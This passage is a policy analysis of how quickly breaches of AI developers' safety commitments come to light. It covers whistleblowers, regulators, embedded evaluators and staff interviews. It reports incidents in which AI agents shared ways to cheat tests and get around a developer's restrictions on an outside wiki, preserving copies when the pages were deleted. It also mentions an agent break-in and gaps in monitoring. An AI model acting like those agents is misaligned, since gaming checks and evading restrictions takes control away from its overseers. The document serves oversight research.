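Suppose that disclosure and harm each arrive at a constant rate after the breach. The rate of disclosure is λ (lambda) and the rate of harm is μ (mu), both per month. If disclosure takes 24 months on average, λ is 1/24. Corrective action follows r months after disclosure, so r is the response lag. The chance that the action comes before the harm is:

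λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−μr)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The first factor, λ/(λ + μ), is the chance that disclosure comes before harm. The second factor, e^(−μr), is the chance that no harm occurs while the regulator or company is responding. We can multiply them because the rate of harm is constant, so a harm that has not yet happened is as likely in the next month as it was in the first.

If disclosure takes 24 months on average and harm takes 12, disclosure comes first one time in three. If the response then takes six months, the chance that no harm occurs in that time is about 0.61, so the overall chance of a response before harm is about 0.20 (1/3 × 0.61). If the average time to disclosure falls to four months, disclosure comes first three times in four, and the chance of a response before harm rises to about 0.45.

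| Average time to disclosure | Response lag | Average time to harm | Chance that action comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.20 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.45 |
| Immediate | 6 months | 12 months | 0.61 |
| 24 months | 1 month | 12 months | 0.31 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 12 months | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.07 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.22 |

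The table's inputs are invented, because nobody has measured how long a broken AI commitment takes to cause harm. With them, if a regulator needs six months to act, an employee who reports the breach on the day it happens still fails to prevent the harm 39% of the time.

The formula applies to a single, sudden harm. If harm builds up over time, as in the earlier example of a missing filter and 500 fraud victims a month, the number of victims depends on the total delay. At that rate, the first row's 30-month delay would mean 15,000 victims, and the second row's 10-month delay would mean 5,000.

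### What does the formula leave out?

**People influence one another.** *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar constant rate to estimate how long conspiracies stay secret. It assumes that everyone who knows has the same small chance of leaking each year, whatever the others do. In a real company, people watch their colleagues before deciding whether to speak up. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), about Britain's National Health Service, models this influence. After someone reports a violation, each colleague gets a slightly different impression of what happened and decides whether to support the whistleblower, and managers see how many do.

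If colleagues wait for one another, some breaches may come out quickly and others hardly at all. Suppose half take an average of four months to come out and the other half take an average of 44. The overall average is still 24 months, but the chance that action comes before harm is 0.29 instead of 0.20. For the slow half, it is 0.13.

Insiders may become more likely to speak after a colleague resigns and less likely after one is dismissed. The rate of harm can also rise as a developer's models become more capable. When rates change, we have to add up the risk month by month. Grimes's original paper did this incorrectly and showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died or left. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error. With fewer people left to talk, the chance that the secret has come out grows more slowly, but it never falls.

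**Harm may be impossible at first.** A developer might skip a safeguard during training and release the model six months later. If no harm can occur before release, those six months cancel the response lag in the example, and the chance of acting in time rises from 0.20 to 0.33 with slow disclosure and from 0.45 to 0.75 with fast disclosure.

**Harm can reveal the breach.** *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. If every harm immediately revealed the breach that caused it, the breaches in the first row would come to light after eight months on average, compared with 24 months if only insiders could expose them. Estimates of insiders' speed based on the dates of public exposure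 would then make insiders seem three times as fast as they were.

### Five kinds of breach

AI developers can break their commitments in very different ways, so one set of rates cannot describe every kind of breach. The last column of the table is based on judgement rather than calculation.

| Breach | Who would know | What outsiders could see | Harm | Which would probably come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
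| Skipped test | The testing team and whoever approves the release | A missing result, if the company promised to publish it | None from the omission itself; sudden if the test would have found a danger | Exposure, if the result should have been public |
| Withheld resource | The team that went short and the people who set budgets | Almost nothing | Research lost gradually, with no identifiable victim | Exposure |
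| Unreported incident | Investigators, lawyers and executives | Traces on other people's systems | Already begun; a repeat could be sudden | Harm |
| Secret training run | Possibly only a small, vetted group | A very large hidden data centre, but little inside a known one | None until someone misuses or steals the model, or it escapes; then sudden | Harm |
| Release past a risk threshold | The staff who rate the risk, and executives | The model's behaviour, but not the internal test results | Sudden or cumulative, from the day of release | Unclear |

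An employee who reports a skipped test will often seem to have raised a false alarm. If one model in twenty would fail the test, skipping it makes no difference for the other nineteen. The employee still has good reason to object, because nobody knows in advance which model would fail.

The distinction between exposure before and after harm is hard to apply when an AI developer withholds a resource it promised, because the shortfall may never cause an injury that anyone can date. Exposure then comes first almost by default. It still did little to help OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer existed by the time the press reported that it had not received the computing power it was promised.

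An unreported incident is different because some harm, or at least a near miss, has already happened, so disclosure can only help prevent the next one. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes how they shared ways to cheat on tests and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

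Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of these edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Some OpenAI investigators had wanted to investigate such activity more widely, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

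Outsiders therefore discovered the activity a little over three months after it began, and some weeks after the officials first knew of it. According to Reuters, the officials kept silent in the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they may have learned of the wiki too late for disclosure to prevent that attack. The moderator saw strange edits in June but probably could not have known where they came from.

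It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any commitment by keeping quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no US law required disclosure. OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

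A developer training a model in secret has to hide either the data centre or what is happening inside it. A very large data centre is difficult to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and can probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The paper considers a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, hard but not impossible to conceal.

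A developer that already owns large data centres can run the forbidden training there alongside its ordinary work, without building a hidden site. Satellite photographs would show nothing unusual, so an insider would have to reveal the training, or an inspector would need access to records of how the company used its chips.

If a developer releases a model that exceeds a risk threshold, outsiders can at least examine the model. They may show that it can do something dangerous, but they can't see whether the company's own tests had already found this. The developer can withdraw the model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if users have downloaded the weights.

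### Why might exposure come early?

Many AI safety commitments are promises to take precautions, such as testing a model or securing its weights, before anything has gone wrong, so an employee can report a broken promise before anyone is hurt. At Theranos, by contrast, patients were at risk from the first day of blood testing.

That extra time helps only if someone uses it to give a warning and someone else acts on it. Boeing's staff had 31 months before the first crash, and none is known to have taken concerns to an outsider in that time. The Bay Area railway's engineers and The Midas Project gave warnings months ahead, but neither warning led to a correction in time.

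Another reason for optimism is that AI companies employ people specifically to look for dangers, and some of them have spoken publicly. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that employees and contractors are likely to notice many of the risks of advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public. A safety researcher who finds a missing safeguard usually has less to confess than the Volkswagen engineers who wrote the cheating software, but the person who knows it is missing may be the engineer who removed it.

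Whistleblowers in other industries often make their first report quickly. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half of the first reports stayed inside the organisation. Where ongoing wrongdoing had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, though some of that time may have passed before the whistleblower found out.

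The sample includes only people who eventually spoke, so it cannot be used to estimate how many never do. The lists also favour famous cases. But the study does support the pattern at Volkswagen and Theranos, where staff objected inside the company long before anything changed.

Staff turnover may help too, because former employees can talk without risking their jobs. David Robinson wrote on leaving OpenAI that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", Bot Mutiny reported. But such quick turnover also leaves fewer employees who can remember what the company promised three years earlier and notice that it has stopped keeping that promise.

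Reporters, watchdogs and outside evaluators are also watching AI companies much more closely than anyone watched Volkswagen's engine software in 2006. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to Koch. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests no court will enforce it.

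Outside scrutiny works best when a breach leaves traces in public. Stan (2026) notes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the two researchers found the edits by searching the open web. They could not have found a skipped test or a missing budget that way. METR had much better access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI brought it in only after the attack.

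A company may also respond to an internal warning before outsiders hear of it. KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns. When such a response works, there is often no breach to expose, so the public record probably understates how often companies respond this way.

### Why might exposure come late?

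**Promises are often ambiguous.** Wang and colleagues conclude from their study of the White House pledges that future commitments need clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them. In the cases so far, vague wording seems to have delayed the response to disclosures more than the disclosures themselves. Jan Leike complained publicly about missing computing power within ten months of OpenAI's promise, but the company could still have argued that it was on schedule. Volkswagen's engineers waited nine years to speak up, even though the law clearly banned defeat devices.

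Ambiguity can also weaken an employee's legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, while a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's SB 53 has since narrowed that gap. But the employee may still have to judge what the developer's safety framework means, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

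**Confidentiality duties and shares give staff reasons to stay quiet.** Even without a clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, employees who own shares may lose money if news of a broken commitment lowers the share price. Beri and Baker add that AI whistleblowers may give up very well-paid careers in a small, close-knit industry. Legal threats probably slowed Erika Cheung at Theranos, but six people told Fortune about OpenAI's missing computing power despite the risk to their shares. Money is therefore a reason to expect fewer or less detailed disclosures, but it doesn't rule them out.

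**Dismissals may frighten the people who remain.** The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared that how the company talked about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account, but colleagues who don't know exactly which rule the three allegedly broke will find it harder to judge what they can safely tell an evaluator.

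The older cases support this worry only in part. Boeing's removal of an outspoken engineer may have kept others quiet. But dismissal can free someone to speak, as it did Sophie Zhang at Facebook and the three OpenAI researchers. People who still have access to new evidence have more to lose by speaking.

**Secrecy is often legitimate in security work.** An employee who publicly describes how thieves could copy a model's weights may help them do it. Early warnings about weak security at OpenAI took about a year and a half to reach the public. The four older cases offer no close parallel, because describing Volkswagen's defeat device to a journalist would not have made the cars more dangerous.

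**AI agents may leave fewer human witnesses.** Developing a leading model has involved hundreds of people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that automation could shrink these teams, and that a violator might tell only a small, vetted and monitored group about the violation.

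Grimes's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The highest of the three leak rates, from a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, is about one person in 4,000 per year. At that rate, a secret would last about 15 years on average if 287 people knew it, and about 200 years if only 20 did.

Those times are far too long, because Grimes deliberately chose low rates. For the FBI case, he assumed that all 500 forensic staff knew, although only 28 specialised in the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the leak rate was about 18 times as high, and the average times fall to about 17 months for 287 people and 12 years for 20. On either assumption, the smaller group keeps a secret many times longer.

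The four older cases cannot test this argument, because human employees did nearly all the relevant work. Even if AI takes over the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives, data centre workers and staff who oversee AI systems. But an electrician at a data centre would not know that the company had skipped a safety test, so the number of people who understand the commitment could fall much faster than the total workforce.

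**Faster progress may bring harm sooner.** In 2026, OpenAI went from its first model rated High for cybersecurity risk to Astra, which it thought might be Critical, in about seven months. By comparison, the first complaint about Theranos took at least 19 months to have any effect. OpenAI's ratings don't measure harm, but they show how quickly the danger can grow.

In the formula, cutting the average time to harm from 12 months to six lowers the chance of acting in time from 0.20 to 0.07, because there is less time both to disclose the breach and to respond. Baker and colleagues also note that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability. That makes a training run easier to hide each year.

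Better models could also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, so faster progress won't necessarily make every harm more common. The risk is greatest when a developer's models improve faster than its safeguards.

### Where does the comparison with older cases fail?

The faults at Volkswagen and Boeing stayed much the same over time. A 737 MAX that flew in 2019 had the same flaw as one delivered in 2017, so an old document still described a current danger. But AI developers replace their models every few months. When Daniel Kokotajlo revealed the trial in India, the finished GPT-4 had long been on general release. A late disclosure about an AI model may therefore reveal little about the current product, although it can still show how the company treats its promises.

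Regulators could also stop most of the harms in the older cases with a grounding, a recall or a laboratory ban, so exposure could still protect many people even after Volkswagen's nine-year delay.

A recall might not fix some AI harms. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer cannot retrieve the copies. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, switching off the model would not stop the epidemic. Bommasani and colleagues say that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm without proper safeguards, but that experts disagree about how likely this is.

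In these cases, corrective action has to come before the theft or the release of the virus. Weights may be stolen months before anyone is hurt, without anyone outside the company noticing. An insider who reveals the weak security a day later may still appear to have spoken in time, because the thieves have not yet used the model.

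## What would shorten the time between knowing and outside action?

The delay came mostly before disclosure at Volkswagen and mostly afterwards at Theranos, so a measure that would have helped at Volkswagen might have done little at Theranos. In the earlier calculation, shortening both delays helped far more than shortening either one alone.

### Promises that an employee can check

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured, spread over four years, but set no interim deadlines. If it had promised equal quarterly instalments, the team would have been due 1.25 units a quarter for every 100 units secured. If it had also agreed to show the team the figures within ten days of each quarter's end, the researchers would have known of any shortfall in the first instalment by 10 October 2023, seven months before Jan Leike complained publicly.

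Written numbers made the breach at Millstone easy to check. But Volkswagen's engineers kept quiet even though they also had a clear rule. A checkable promise removes doubt about whether there is anything to report, but not the fear of reporting it. Checkable promises may also lead companies to promise less, because a developer that expects a fine for missing a number will choose one it can easily meet.

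### Where can an employee report?

In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. Employees can therefore compare the rules with what managers tell them, and outsiders can criticise the gaps. But publishing the policy doesn't oblige anyone to act, and by the employees' account, executives added no security measures after the 2026 e-mails about poor monitoring.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to let safety staff report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must update whoever made a report each month on the investigation, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Staff can also go straight to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The monthly updates should shorten the time before an employee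 goes outside the company, because someone who gets only empty replies learns early that the internal route has failed.

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can send questions back through it. A similar tool would have helped investigators follow up on the complaint Tyler Shultz made about Theranos under a false name.

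No public case appears to have begun through either channel. California's attorney general doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports until January 2027, so employees may have used the law even though there are no figures yet.

Aviation offers better evidence. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation names two whistleblowers who contacted it after the 2020 law protected manufacturers' employees, but one came from the FAA, whose staff already had similar protection. The FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in 2023. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The agency received 126 reports in the first five months of that year, a monthly rate about 27 times that of 2023.

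The protection was the same in both years, so it can't explain the jump. Employees may have found new faults or decided that someone would finally listen. The second explanation would mean that they had been holding back reports. The counts don't show how many reports were right or how long employees had known about the problems they reported.

Another aviation reporting channel, run by NASA, covers people who are themselves at fault. Pilots and others who report their own unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system might protect an AI engineer who switched off a safeguard by mistake, but it would not have protected Volkswagen's engineers, because they cheated deliberately.

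Legal advice seems to help disclosures withstand challenge more than it speeds them up. According to AIWI, Frances Haugen's lawyer at Whistleblower Aid also helped her plan the release of the Facebook documents, which still came four months after she left. Advice matters most to people who don't know what they may lawfully say, and employees at OpenAI are more likely to be in that position since the October dismissals. It can also be expensive. Whistleblower Aid raised the target of Haugen's public appeal from $10,000 to $50,000, and Shultz's parents had spent far more.

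### Do rewards make people speak sooner?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In a study of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and such suits are common, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so money may not explain the whole gap.

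*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) addressed that problem by comparing suits under the same Act when court rulings made the expected payment larger or smaller. Larger payments led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that many of the extra suits had merit.

Neither study measures the disclosure lag. Rewards could lengthen it, because a fraud that runs longer produces a larger recovery for the whistleblower to share in. US law discourages waiting by generally paying only the first person to file, and the SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay.

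Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. An AI regulator with a small technical staff could lose months sorting through bad reports.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If it paid them 10% to 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, they would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company. The penalties would have to be much larger for rewards to persuade many employees there to report.

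### Who can test a claim and stop the activity?

The New York official who answered Shultz recognised the violation at once but could not close a laboratory in California. AI oversight is similarly split between those who can recognise a problem and those who can act on it. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a small staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR could publish its findings but could not make Anthropic change anything.

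California's attorney general can seek penalties in court, but that is slow. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and restrict their sale in the EU. Of the bodies an AI company's employee could approach, the Commission's AI Office therefore comes closest to the regulators that grounded the 737 MAX. But banning a model from the European market would not stop a company from training it or using it internally in California.

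### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator already working inside the company could test an employee's claim in days, without waiting for an inspection.

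The terms the companies then announced differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the first arrangement, between Anthropic and METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their own conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

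| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (six people, four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and records, which differ by assessor; no internal Slack messages |
| Talking to staff | METR held about fifteen interviews in an eleven-week stay | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
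| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |

The ban on Transluce publicly reporting results from internal-only models could cause the longest delay, because exposure prevents harm most easily before a model is released. But Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's directors could still act on them.

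The rules on conversations also weaken the assessors as a channel for insiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know where to look.

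OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to say whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model working against its users. The four assessments also concern how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them, so they apparently wouldn't cover a broken promise about a team's computing power.

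Anthropic's terms are better, but METR still depends on the company's consent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that such limits exist because some information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. When evidence is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

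*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR should not count as one, because Anthropic can revoke its authority at will and METR acknowledges close social ties to AI companies' staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, which answers part of the objection. Only a law could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their independence.

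Some early evidence suggests that deep access shortens the delay. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the claim was more tentative in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public could read about the difference within about three months, whereas the same step took at least 20 months for Facebook's XCheck programme.

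During a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its own agents, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. METR published the finding in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models, although the Hugging Face break-in had given it another strong reason to do so.

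Information can also leak from any outside organisation with access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, at one point trying to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

### Interviewing the staff

A hotline works only if someone decides to use it. Baker and colleagues propose that states verifying compliance with an international AI agreement should also have inspectors interview the people who do the work and look for inconsistencies in their answers. If confidential interviews were routine, nobody would have to come forward unprompted, and a person who revealed something would not stand out from colleagues who had also been interviewed.

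How well random interviews work depends on how many people know of a violation and would admit it. Suppose 287 people work on a model, as in the GPT-4 example, and inspectors interview 30 of them at random each quarter. If four people know of a violation and would admit it when asked, inspectors have a 36% chance of interviewing at least one of them in a quarter and an 83% chance in a year. If only one person would admit it, the chances fall to 10% and 36%.

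Baker and colleagues say that interviews are relatively simple and have strong precedents, but that it is unclear how well they work, because accomplices may lie successfully. Better lie detection might help, though they warn that governments could abuse it. They also propose whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and no public disclosure. These restrictions would limit leaks but leave the public dependent on the inspectors.

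Evaluators already use a mild version of this. METR drew on interviews with key Anthropic employees for a 2025 review. Such interviews help evaluators understand a company's argument, but key employees are not a random sample, and someone hiding a breach is unlikely to put forward the person most likely to reveal it.

### What would staff stop writing down?

If employees expect outsiders to read their documents, some will write fewer of them. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress evidence of this. They said that within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, the company tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, whose communications are often confidential in court, or describe their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing safety research.

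If AI companies did the same, an employee might still know about a breach but have no slide or email to prove it. SB 53 requires developers to keep anything they redact from their published safety documents for five years, but that wouldn't preserve a warning an engineer gave only aloud.
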